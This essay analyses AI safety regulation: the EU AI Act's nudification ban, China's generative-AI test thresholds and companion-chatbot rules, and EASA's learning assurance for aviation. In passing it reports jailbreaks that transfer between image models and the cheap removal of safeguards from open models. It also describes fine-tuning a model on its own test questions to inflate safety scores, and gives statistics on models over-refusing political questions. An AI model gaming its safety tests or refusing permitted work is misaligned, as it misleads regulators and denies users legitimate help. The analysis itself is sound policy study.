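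In June, Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus, which contains the new ban, by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Michael McNamara, who helped lead Parliament's work on it, made the usual case for a design-stage duty. He said victims had been "left to seek a remedy" after finding an image, and "now we are stopping it at source" (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

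### What the ban covers

The ban consists of two new points in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, unless the person explicitly consented to that material. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material as EU criminal law defines it, with no exception for consent.

The European Union explains in the preamble to its amending regulation that "realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, not the setting, so a lifelike nude on the moon counts but a cartoon doesn't. Point (ba) also excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. It therefore doesn't cover an ordinary bikini edit of a real woman, although she may have a claim under privacy law. Many users asked Grok for such edits, so a company could comply with point (ba) and still allow many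 of the images that caused the scandal.

Providers breach the ban in two situations. The first is when the system's intended purpose is to make such material. An app for creating intimate images of real adults can be lawful only if it has a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown.

The second situation applies to general-purpose products. To find the provider in breach, a regulator has to establish both that the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the forbidden output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and that adequate safeguards are missing.

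Stanciuc writes that the ban also covers anyone who uses an app to make sexual-abuse imagery. That is too broad, because the AI Act doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons. If a pupil makes a fake nude of a classmate, the police would have to rely on criminal law.

### Foreseeable and reproducible

Foreseeability will rarely be hard to establish. Since the Grok scandal, any company that lets users upload and edit photos of people can foresee that some users will ask for nudes. The provider of a model trained only on floor plans could argue that it had no reason to expect such images. That argument is much weaker for a general model whose developer removed nudity from the training data, because image generators can combine concepts they learned separately.

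"Reproducible" is harder to interpret. Many image generators start from random noise set by a number called the seed. The same request with the same seed and settings normally produces the same image, so almost every output is literally reproducible, even a very rare one. It makes more sense to ask how often a request produces a forbidden image across different seeds.

Suppose a certain request produces a forbidden image in 1% of attempts, and each attempt takes ten seconds. Someone who keeps trying for 50 minutes has a 95% chance of getting at least one. A regulator could reasonably call this reproducible, although 99% of attempts fail. A single forbidden image among ten million ordinary requests, which nobody can reproduce with other seeds, looks much more like an accident.

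To argue that an incident was an accident, a provider needs to have kept the request, the random seed and the model version. It can then repeat the request with several hundred new seeds and report how often the model produces prohibited imagery, if the test is legal.

### How much modification is "significant"?

The preamble confirms that providers must account for foreseeable ways around their safeguards that need no significant technical modification. These include jailbreaks, because a user who rewords a request hasn't modified the system.

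In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Mindgard found that a jailbreak that had worked on ChatGPT also worked on Grok (Axios, *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). Once researchers report an attack on one company's product, competitors can hardly call the same attack unforeseeable.

At the other extreme, retraining a model on a large new collection of images is presumably significant. Many real cases fall in between. For example, a user with almost no skill can download a small add-on that somebody else trained and load it into an image generator in minutes. The add-on may alter few of the weights but can change the output completely. It is unclear whether "significant" refers to the size of the change, its effect or the effort it takes. Effort seems the best reading, because the clause appears to separate what an ordinary user can do from what takes an expert.

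### Reliable, adequate and reasonable

Article 5 requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the forbidden output. The preamble is more lenient. Under it, safeguards are adequate if they are reasonable for the specific system, match the state of the art, and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output.

EU courts use a preamble to interpret an article but not to override it. A provider whose filter occasionally fails will cite the words "sufficiently reduce", while a regulator will cite "reliably". The provider needs measurements under either reading because of the word "demonstrably".

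The two conditions for adequacy under the EU ban work well together, because a provider that does as well as its competitors must still show that its safeguards work. Connecticut's chatbot law, by contrast, refers only to industry standards.

The preamble gives examples of measures at every stage of development:

| Stage | Measures in the preamble | Evidence a provider could offer | What this evidence can miss |
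| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Data cleaning | Share of planted test images that the filter removed | Forbidden images the model can compose from harmless ones |
| Training | Refusal training | Refusal rates for forbidden and harmless requests | Requests worded in ways nobody tested |
| Product | Prompt guardrails, output controls, content filters | Share of forbidden requests that the whole product stops | Attacks that testers didn't think of |
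| Use | Usage restrictions, abuse detection, a system for reports | Number of reports, time to a fix, results of retests | Misuse that nobody reports |

None of these measures is compulsory by itself. A provider may combine them, but it can't assume that multiplying their failure rates gives the failure rate of the whole product. Suppose refusal training stops 90% of forbidden requests and an output filter catches 95% of forbidden images in a separate test. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of forbidden requests succeed. But if the wording that defeats the refusals also tends to produce images the filter misses, the filter might catch only half of the images that get past the refusals, and 5% of forbidden requests would succeed. The provider has to test the whole product to measure the actual rate.

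Published tests suggest that some cases will be easy for regulators to decide. AI Forensics, a European watchdog, tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request, without a jailbreak or a modified model (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). It would be hard to call those tools' safeguards adequate.

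The largest companies are a harder case. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked, but that users can get around the blocks. The preamble lists this kind of safeguard, but the law sets no failure rate at which the companies would be in breach.

### The pressure to over-block

A provider can reduce its legal risk by making its filter stricter, but the filter will then block more harmless images. Suppose a service receives ten million image requests a day, of which 1,000 seek a forbidden image. Refusal training stops 900 of these, and an output filter checks the rest:

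| | Normal filter | Strict filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden images caught, out of 100 | 95 | 99 |
| Forbidden images that get through each day | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless images blocked | 0.5% | 3% |
| Harmless images blocked each day | about 50,000 | about 300,000 |

The strict filter stops four more forbidden images a day and blocks 250,000 more harmless ones. Many people would accept this if the harmless images were holiday photos and the four forbidden ones showed schoolgirls. The choice is harder if the blocked images include medical illustrations and works of art. Article 5 penalises blocking too little but not blocking too much, so a cautious provider will choose the strict filter.

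Consent makes the problem harder because software can't determine from a photo whether the person in it agreed to a nude edit, or whether the user is that person. The simplest solution is to refuse all such edits, including lawful ones. That is reasonable for a general chatbot, whose users lose little. The preamble specifically protects medical uses and virtual clothes fitting, and providers of these services will need a more precise filter or a way to record consent.

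### How fast must a provider fix a failure?

Safeguards must also "correct observed or reported misuse", so a provider that tested carefully before release can still break the law if it ignores misuse afterwards. The clause sets no deadline, but X restricted Grok's image editing only after users had made millions of images, and a regulator would probably call a similar delay inadequate today.

A good fix blocks variations of the reported request as well as the request itself. The provider should test those variations, rerun its older tests to check that the fix broke nothing else, and record how long all this took. This is fairly easy when the model runs on the provider's own servers. The preamble suggests that such providers could also track misuse, as long as they respect privacy law. A provider can't track how people use a model that runs on their own computers.

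### Guidelines on the first day

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission published draft guidelines on how it applies and invited comments until 8 January 2027 (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). Providers therefore had to comply before they had time to study the draft. Cooley points out that the ban does not exempt systems already on the market.

The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late, but it started this ban without any standards. The difference is defensible because the developer of an app that advertises fake nudes doesn't need a standard to know that the app is illegal, and another year's delay would have meant more victims. This argument is less convincing for a general image generator with good but imperfect filters.

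The new guidelines will complement the European Commission's earlier guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which the Commission describes as non-binding, with authoritative interpretation left to the EU's Court of Justice. Even if such guidelines set a precise failure rate, it would not bind a court, though a provider that met it would have a strong argument that its safeguards were adequate.

A single rate would also be a poor rule, because the result depends on how hard the testers try. Requiring a common set of tests, with separate results for plain requests and skilled attacks, would be more useful. Providers should report how many harmless requests they refuse, so that a company can't get a perfect score by refusing everything.

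### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies or update their safeguards. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, warned in an April 2026 paper against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by others. According to Köver's summary, this liability would paralyse free research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it.

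Köver thinks the new rules account for this. Someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the modified system. The preamble also allows regulators to consider whether a model was released as open source when deciding what corrections are reasonable.

This doesn't fully protect the original developer. If an ordinary user can switch off the safeguards without significant technical modification, the developer's own release may already meet the definition of a banned system. A developer has a better defence if the safeguards are part of the weights, but researchers have often removed them cheaply through further training. It is also unclear when the ban applies to weights published alone. It covers AI "systems", and under the AI Act a model generally becomes a system only when somebody adds components such as a user interface.

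Other critics think the ban is too narrow. In *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, including about one in six of the women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. But only eight of them had manipulated images online at the time. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudification tool next to a politician's portrait or biography. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these sites and the misuse of open models.

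The two criticisms are compatible. Regulators could pursue whoever turns an open model into a ready-made nudification service, and whoever advertises it, without making every researcher who publishes a model liable. The Commission has started with distribution, asking Google, Apple and Meta on 2 December what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

The fines may not deter small operators much. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the lower of the two applies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A small company that runs a nudification app and has an annual turnover of €1 million can therefore be fined at most €70,000.

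### Testing can itself be a crime

The most direct way to test a safeguard is to try to make the system produce a forbidden image. If the attempt succeeds, the tester may have committed a crime. EU law requires member states to criminalise producing and possessing child sexual abuse material "without right", and such material can include realistic synthetic images.

Point (bb) makes an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence. The preamble gives red-teaming, or deliberately trying to break a system's safeguards, as an example of legitimate use. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, also says the defence can cover authorised testing. But the AI Act only refers to defences in national law and doesn't create one. In a country without a clear defence, a tester could be prosecuted for gathering the evidence a provider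 needs.

Testing is easier for images of adults because a provider can recruit volunteers who consent to the use of their photos. The filter can't detect consent, so the results should also apply to people who haven't consented.

Nobody can recruit children for such a test. Testers can use harmless substitutes, as in the experiments on data filtering, but the results may not carry over to real abuse imagery. A provider can also disconnect the image generator and count how many forbidden requests the chatbot refuses. This is safer, but it doesn't test the output filter. An organisation that may lawfully hold known abuse images could run the filter on those, though the filter might do worse on newly generated ones.

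In November 2025 the UK government proposed a more direct solution, under which ministers would authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce abuse images. It also planned safeguards to prevent leaks of illegal material and protect testers' wellbeing. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the idea but argued that developers should be required to test their models. That seems right, because a developer that expects bad results has little reason to volunteer.

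The UK has also made it an offence to make or supply nudification tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) provides police guidance on these offences. A developer can more easily judge what its model might do, and whether it is safe to release, if the law allows someone to test it first.

### Minnesota's law

Minnesota has its own nudification law, which xAI, the developer of Grok, is challenging. The bill that state senator Erin Maye Quade introduced in 2025 would have prohibited operators from letting people use their services to turn a photo into a nude, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. Unlike the EU's ban, the bill had no test of adequate safeguards. A company would have known exactly what the law required, but one successful jailbreak could have put it in breach.

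Two legal scholars, Wayne Unger and Riana Pfefferkorn, told the Associated Press in 2025 that the bill was too broad to survive a court challenge. They cited the constitutional protection of free speech and a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users create. The second objection may be weaker for a chatbot, because the company's own model makes the image, even if a user asks for it.

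In the preamble, the EU defends the ban as a proportionate limit on free expression, partly because providers of general systems need only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This wording leaves providers unsure how much protection is enough, but it makes the ban easier to defend in court because an occasional failure doesn't automatically break the law.

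## What happens when a regulator sets numbers, as China has?

China gives companies figures that European and American laws leave out. Its national standard for generative AI sets a maximum share of harmful content in training data, a minimum share of acceptable answers, and the number of samples to check. More than 1,200 services have completed the official filing process that the standard supports. But companies write most of the test themselves, and a model can pass even if it fails every question about several of the listed harms.

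### From a law to a question bank

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Much of their wording is as open-ended as the AI Act's. Article 7, for example, requires "effective measures" to improve the quality of training data.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment of every service offered to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final wording is narrower, but it presumably still covers any popular chatbot that people can ask about politics.

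TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee that works with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published the tests in February 2024, less than eight months after the law. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, explains that they gave the Article 17 assessment a clear standard. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 with nearly the same figures. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but its introduction says that it supports filing, testing and evaluation.

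TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lets a company do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. For each provision, the assessor writes "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaches evidence. A company that used a different measure can explain it and prove that it works equally well. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report. The report ends with an overall conclusion that the service meets all, some or none of the requirements, but the TC260 document doesn't specify which conclusion is enough for filing.

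The company submits the report through its local cyberspace office, and the CAC completes the filing. An app that only calls another company's filed model goes through a simpler local registration. Both kinds of service must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

### The current figures

| What the company checks | Figure in the 2025 standard | Where it stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
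| Each data source, before and after collection | Reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful | Main text |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video), 96% acceptable | Reference method |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data, 98% acceptable | Reference method |
| Test bank | At least 2,000 questions, updated monthly | Reference method |
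| Answers | At least 1,000 questions from the bank, 90% acceptable | Threshold in main text, test in reference method |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500, 95% refused | Reference method |
| Questions it should answer | At least 300 from a bank of 500, no more than 5% refused | Reference method |

All these percentages are the same as in 2024, but their status is weaker. The 2024 document required the sampling checks and refusal rates, while the 2025 standard puts them in an appendix "for reference". A company that follows the appendix still has to reach every figure to count as compliant.

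The 90% threshold applies to what the model itself generates, before any filter changes it, so a company can't pass by putting a strict filter around a badly trained model. The threshold is one of the few numerical rules that apply to a trained model rather than to the finished product.

The two refusal rates also work well together, because a model that refuses everything fails on the questions it should answer. The EU's ban on sexual-abuse imagery sets no similar limit on refusing acceptable requests.

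### What the numbers permit

Suppose a company has filtered a billion documents and 96% of them are acceptable. The remaining 40 million are illegal or harmful, and the corpus can still pass. The software check looks stricter at 98%, but software misses some bad documents. If it recognises only half of them, it will flag 2% of the corpus, which will pass that check too.

A random sample of 4,000 documents estimates the share of bad ones to within about 0.6 percentage points, even in a corpus of a billion, because the margin of error barely depends on the size of the corpus. The software check covers 100 million documents, but the extra volume adds little accuracy because the software makes the same mistakes throughout.

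Percentage limits are a poor way to control content that is rare but very serious. In LAION-5B, known links to suspected child abuse material made up about one entry in 1.8 million. The standard's 5% limit for a source is roughly 90,000 times higher. The standard separately requires companies to filter all training data for illegal content, but it sets no minimum share of each kind that the filter must catch.

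The result also depends on what counts as a source. The standard's examples include a domain name and an open-source dataset. Suppose a website has 90,000 news pages, 1% of them harmful, and a forum with 10,000 pages, 20% of them harmful. The forum would fail if it were counted as a separate source. If the whole domain is counted as one source, 2,900 of its 100,000 pages are harmful, or 2.9%, so the company may collect all of it.

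Averages can also hide failures in the model's answers. The standard lists 31 harms, and the test bank needs at least 50 questions on each of 17 of them and at least 20 on each of the other 14, which include invasion of privacy and danger to people's physical or mental health. In a bank of 2,000 questions with the minimum 20 on each of those 14 harms, a model could fail every question on nine of them, 180 in all. If it answered everything else acceptably, it would score about 91% and usually pass.

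The bank consists of questions about risky subjects, so a 90% pass rate doesn't mean that one in ten ordinary answers is illegal. The regulator uses the figures to help decide which services may launch, but the open duty still applies after launch. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem (for instance by further training), and report it to the authorities.

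### What a question bank rewards

The company writes its own bank of test questions. The bank must cover every harm and every language the service supports, but the standard doesn't specify how difficult the questions must be. One company could ask its model in plain words how to stalk a colleague, while another could hide the same request in a short story. Their scores would look comparable, even though the second company's test was much harder.

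The standard also suggests training on test questions. It proposes, as one way to make a model safer, building a bank of questions that provoke risky outputs, using it to "optimize the model", and then testing again. This is good engineering practice if the final test uses new questions, but the standard doesn't require the training and assessment banks to be different.

Suppose a model fails 400 of the 2,000 questions. The company writes a safe answer to each of the 400 and fine-tunes the model on them. The model now passes 98% of the question bank. If it has mostly learned those particular wordings, it may still fail almost 20% of new questions on the same subjects. The company also writes the monthly updates, which help only if the new questions are really different.

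The regulator could easily remedy this by keeping a secret bank of questions and drawing a few hundred from it for each filing. Companies would then do better by teaching the model the general rule than by drilling it on known examples.

### Which harms, and who decides?

Eight of the 31 harms fall under violations of "socialist core values". They include terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which many countries restrict in some form. They also include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming "the national image". The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

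A government that rejects political censorship could still use this method, sampling training data and setting thresholds for stolen personal data or encouragement of suicide. But it couldn't simply delete the political items and keep the rest, because the numbers also reflect Chinese priorities. The keyword list needs at least 200 terms for each of the eight "core values" harms and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, but has no minimum for privacy or health. The bank of questions the model should refuse is only required to cover the "core values" harms and discrimination.

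A numerical threshold also leaves much of the vagueness in place, because people still have to judge which documents are harmful. Suppose two people check the same 4,000 documents for harm to the national image and the other harms on the list. One finds 120 bad documents, so 97% are acceptable and the corpus passes. The other is stricter and finds 200, so only 95% are acceptable and the corpus fails. The standard requires companies to write down how they recognise each harm in the model's answers, but leaves the criteria up to them.

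Under the standard, the bank of questions that a model should answer has to cover China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. So models are meant to discuss politics in an approved way rather than avoid it altogether.

Independent tests suggest that Chinese models often refuse to answer political questions. In January 2025 the testing company Promptfoo sent 1,360 prompts on politically sensitive subjects to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, which refused about 85% of them. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions and found that the Chinese ones refused much more often.

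Neither study shows that the standard caused the refusals, since China's older censorship laws also apply to chatbots. But the results are consistent with the incentives the standard creates. The company decides which bank a question belongs in, so a cautious company can put almost every sensitive question in the bank of questions to refuse. The 5% limit on unnecessary refusals then hardly restricts it.

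### Many filings, little visible enforcement

The filing system has grown quickly. By the end of 2025, companies had filed 748 services, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, with another 955 apps registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Officials completed 133 filings in September and October, more than two a day. In Beijing, where companies had filed 216 models by February, the process took two months on average (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

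These figures show that the rules haven't stopped Chinese companies from launching products, but not that the products are safe. The notice doesn't report how many applications officials rejected or what the successful ones scored, so an outsider can't tell whether the thresholds keep anyone out.

Two months is also a long time for a product that changes every week. The standard requires companies to repeat their own assessment after "important" updates, but doesn't define "important". The Americans who translated the Standardization Administration of China's text doubt that its stricter measures can be enforced, given the industry's "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration".

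Rules without numbers may have had even less effect. The Interim Measures required providers to prevent minors from becoming addicted to generative AI. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports that this clause came with no details and no follow-up enforcement.

### Rules about what a service is for

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) addressed addiction again in draft rules on human-like AI, published in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025). The draft covered services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication and interact emotionally with people, which could have included almost any chatbot.

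The Cyberspace Administration of China's final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. A Tokyo law firm translated them into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They apply only to "continuous" emotional interaction, and exclude work assistants, customer service and teaching tools that don't involve it.

Two articles cover behaviour that US states tried to regulate in their chatbot laws. Article 8 prohibits pleasing users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. A regulator may therefore have to prove damage as well as flattery, whereas New York's act doesn't require proof of damage. Article 10 prohibits providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent.

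Article 10 comes closer than most laws to regulating the training objective. If a company's reward included a term for increasing users' emotional dependence, the code would be good evidence of a prohibited goal, but dependence that arises as a side effect is as hard to bring under Article 10 as under Colorado's draft rules. Article 10 also requires companies to introduce safety measures at the same time as the features they protect against, which is plainly a design-stage duty.

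Article 11 even names training methods. Providers should make outputs safer through methods such as negative sampling, which uses examples of what the model should not do, and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to make it fail. An inspector can check whether a company used these methods, but the article doesn't specify how well they have to work.

The final text dropped or softened some of the draft's most demanding rules. The draft required a human to take over a conversation when a user clearly brought up self-harm. The final version requires the provider to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact, but a human no longer has to take over. The draft also required companies to get separate consent to train on any conversation data, while the final version requires it only for sensitive personal information. Singer and Sheehan had expected the CAC to relax this rule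 because almost all companies use such data.

Most of the remaining figures concern things ordinary software can count. Providers must remind people of the time after every two hours of continuous use. They must also submit a safety assessment before launch, after major changes, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The assessment covers users' ages and how long they spend on the service, but the rules set no limit for flattery or dependence.

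This is probably because nobody knows how to write one. A useful test of dependence would have to follow users over time, and a company can't do that with 2,000 questions before launch.

A technical standard may fill some of the gaps. By February 2026, TC260 had asked for proposals. Singer and Sheehan describe one by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee, under which a conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system is actively recognising emotions, the results affect its replies, and the system shows a "structured empathetic style".

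The proposal suits a product with a separate emotion detector that an inspector can find and switch off. A language model can respond to sadness without a separate detector, because it learned to do so from its training text. An inspector would have to infer from the replies whether the model was "recognising" emotions.

Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final rules for imprecise definitions and for not making clear which companies they regulate. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and risk tests in advance. They also want the rules to consider users' mental condition when identifying vulnerable people. That makes sense, since a lonely 40-year-old may be in more danger than a cheerful 17-year-old. But to assess users' mental condition, the provider would have to collect or infer very private information.

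### Are numbers better than open standards?

Numbers let a company check whether it complies. A Chinese chatbot company can run its tests in a few days and know whether it reached the figures, while the European firm with the hiring model can't find out whether 94% accuracy is "appropriate". The regulator can also find a breach from a score of 88% without first proving what a reasonable developer would have done.

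China also shows that setting numbers needn't take years. TC260 produced its tests in months, while Europe's committee needed more than three years for a standard on quality management. Companies helped to write both, but the Chinese standard at least lists its drafters, who include people from Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The European committee keeps its members' names confidential.

The speed had drawbacks, however. The Chinese documents don't explain why 96% is enough for training data or 90% for answers, or what harm the remaining share might do. The standard gives a company that reaches 90% no reason to aim for 95%. The percentages also stayed the same from 2024 to 2025, although the models improved greatly. A duty tied to "the state of the art" would have become stricter over that period, at least if somebody enforced it.

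The format of the test is going out of date faster than the percentages. It checks a model's answers, but companies now sell agents that send messages, run programs and spend money. An agent could give acceptable answers and still delete a customer's files. The 2024 document told providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it included no test for these risks. The 2025 standard dropped the warning.

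Singer and Sheehan think combining general regulations with detailed standards is promising if officials do it well, because officials can revise a standard more easily than a law. They warn that doing it badly could leave companies with both vague laws and overly rigid demands. China's rules for generative AI have some of both faults but would be fairly easy to improve. With a separate threshold for each serious harm, a model couldn't pass on a good average while failing completely on privacy or self-harm, and publishing the scores would let outsiders see whether anyone fails.

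Other countries could use such figures as a minimum and keep an open duty for harms that nobody can yet measure. Regulators could then catch careless companies easily, while the open duty would still apply to a company that passed every test but ignored evidence that its users were being harmed.

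## How have aviation, medicine and car makers adapted their software rules?

Regulators of aircraft and medical devices approved safety-critical software long before machine learning, and have since adapted their procedures to learned models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has guidance for every stage of training a neural network. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some retraining of a medical device in advance. Both approaches are much more specific than the AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy", but they only work for models built for a narrow task, and EASA doesn't yet accept neural networks for the most dangerous tasks.

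### From a requirement to a line of code

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The closer the level is to A, the more evidence the maker needs.

Suppose an aircraft must sound a warning if it is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers break this requirement down until it is detailed enough to program from, and then write the code:

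```
if height < 500 and not gear_down:
    sound_warning()
```

They record which requirement each piece of code implements, and which code implements each requirement. If no requirement explains a line, they have to justify it or take it out. They write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests here:

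| Height | Landing gear | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 feet | Up | Warning |
| 600 feet | Up | No warning |
| 400 feet | Down | No warning |

Aviation relies on this tracing because testing alone can't demonstrate the safety regulators require. They want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A maker would need three billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate that by the 3/n rule.

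### Where the chain breaks

Suppose a company trains a neural network to find the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. The company can still write the requirement, such as finding the runway from three miles away, and the code that runs the network is ordinary software. But the detailed design between them, which in other software an engineer writes and a colleague can check, is missing. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing aviation's standard for machine learning, identifies this gap. Training produces that design as a set of weights, and nobody can trace a weight to a function the aircraft needs.

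The coverage test also fails, though less obviously, because a typical network performs the same multiplications on every image. A single photograph can therefore run almost every line of its code, and the company could report 100% coverage for a network that detects no runways at dusk.

The usual rules still work for the code that runs the finished network and for the systems around it, so EASA keeps them. It needs a replacement only for the part that training produces.

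### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA calls the replacement "learning assurance" and set it out in a concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper isn't binding, but EASA was already applying earlier versions to certification projects in 2023, according to its AI roadmap from that year. It did so through special conditions, which are requirements for an individual product. One of the paper's worked cases is a visual landing system like the runway detector.

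The company first defines the network's "operational design domain", the conditions in which it must work. For the runway detector, these might include distance, altitude, time of day, weather and camera blur, each with a permitted range. The ranges can depend on one another, so the company could allow night landings only in clear weather. The finished system must also monitor whether it is still operating in these conditions.

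The next requirements are that the company can trace every image to its source, check the labels, and show that the images cover the declared conditions. One method in the paper is to divide the conditions into boxes and count the images in each. Five parameters split into ten bands each give 100,000 boxes, so at 20 images per box, the company needs two million images.

EASA is less demanding about the tests of the trained network, which have to cover every combination of bands for each pair of parameters. Five parameters make ten pairs with 100 combinations each, so the tests have to cover only 1,000 combinations. But they could miss a failure that occurs only with low sun, a wet runway and a steep approach together.

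Whether data are "sufficiently representative", as the AI Act requires, is easier to judge here because an inspector can compare the images with conditions the company has declared. But the method has limits because, according to the paper, nobody can list every possible background in an image. EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways of complying. According to the concept paper, the project found that assessing whether data are complete takes case-by-case work and a lot of expert judgement.

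Before training, the company must record the type of network, the training algorithm, how it sets the initial weights, and the performance it expects. It must also explain how the training objective relates to the performance measures that matter for safety. Few chatbot laws address the training objective this directly.

This explanation can reveal a serious mistake. Suppose detector A misplaces the runway by two metres in every image, while detector B is off by one metre in 999 images out of 1,000 and by 500 metres in the other. B's average error is (999 + 500) / 1,000, or about 1.5 metres, so B scores better on an objective that minimises average error, even though a pilot would much rather have A.

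The company then tests the trained network on images it didn't use in training. It adds noise, snow and fog to the images, tries images from outside the declared conditions, and searches for inputs that might fool the network. If bad results lead the engineers to retrain the network, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design. They then convert the network to run on the aircraft's own computer and test it again there. EASA doesn't accept systems that keep learning in operation, so the network has to stay as it is after approval.

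### Showing that it generalises

EASA also wants a number for how much worse the network might do in service than in development. The company has to show that, with probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap G between the two error rates is smaller than some ε. One classic result from learning theory, which the concept paper quotes, gives

G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training images and d, the "VC dimension", measures how complex the patterns are that this type of model can fit. Take d = 1 million, which is modest for a neural network, with N = 10 million and δ = 5%. The formula then limits the gap to 55 percentage points, which is useless. To get it down to one point, the company would need about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that these limits are often too loose for large networks unless the company has an unreasonable amount of data.

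The alternative is to use a large test set of new images. A standard formula, √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), gives the margin of error at confidence 1 − δ, and it doesn't depend on how complex the network is. With n = 100,000 independent images, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most 0.4 percentage points above the measured one.

However, the images have to be independent. If the 100,000 images are video frames from 200 landings, they may provide little more information than 200 independent images, and the margin would then be almost nine points. So even in aviation, the evidence that a network generalises comes mainly from statistics on a well-chosen sample, much as it does for the clinic's chatbot, although the aviation sample is better because the company knows what it is sampling from.

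This helps explain why EASA will initially accept learned components on aircraft only up to level C. A failure at that level could greatly increase the crew's workload or cause some injuries but would not be catastrophic. The limit is level D for unsupervised learning, which uses training data without labels. A runway detector could therefore help a pilot who has other instruments, but it couldn't be the only guidance for a landing in fog.

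### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so it translates some of the same open-ended duties that the European standards committee has struggled with. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and includes supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025).

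EASA's proposal is a general framework. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply it to individual fields of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA was still moving towards those field-specific requirements in September 2026. EASA (2026) has also published a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training on a reward) and systems that operate with no human present. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

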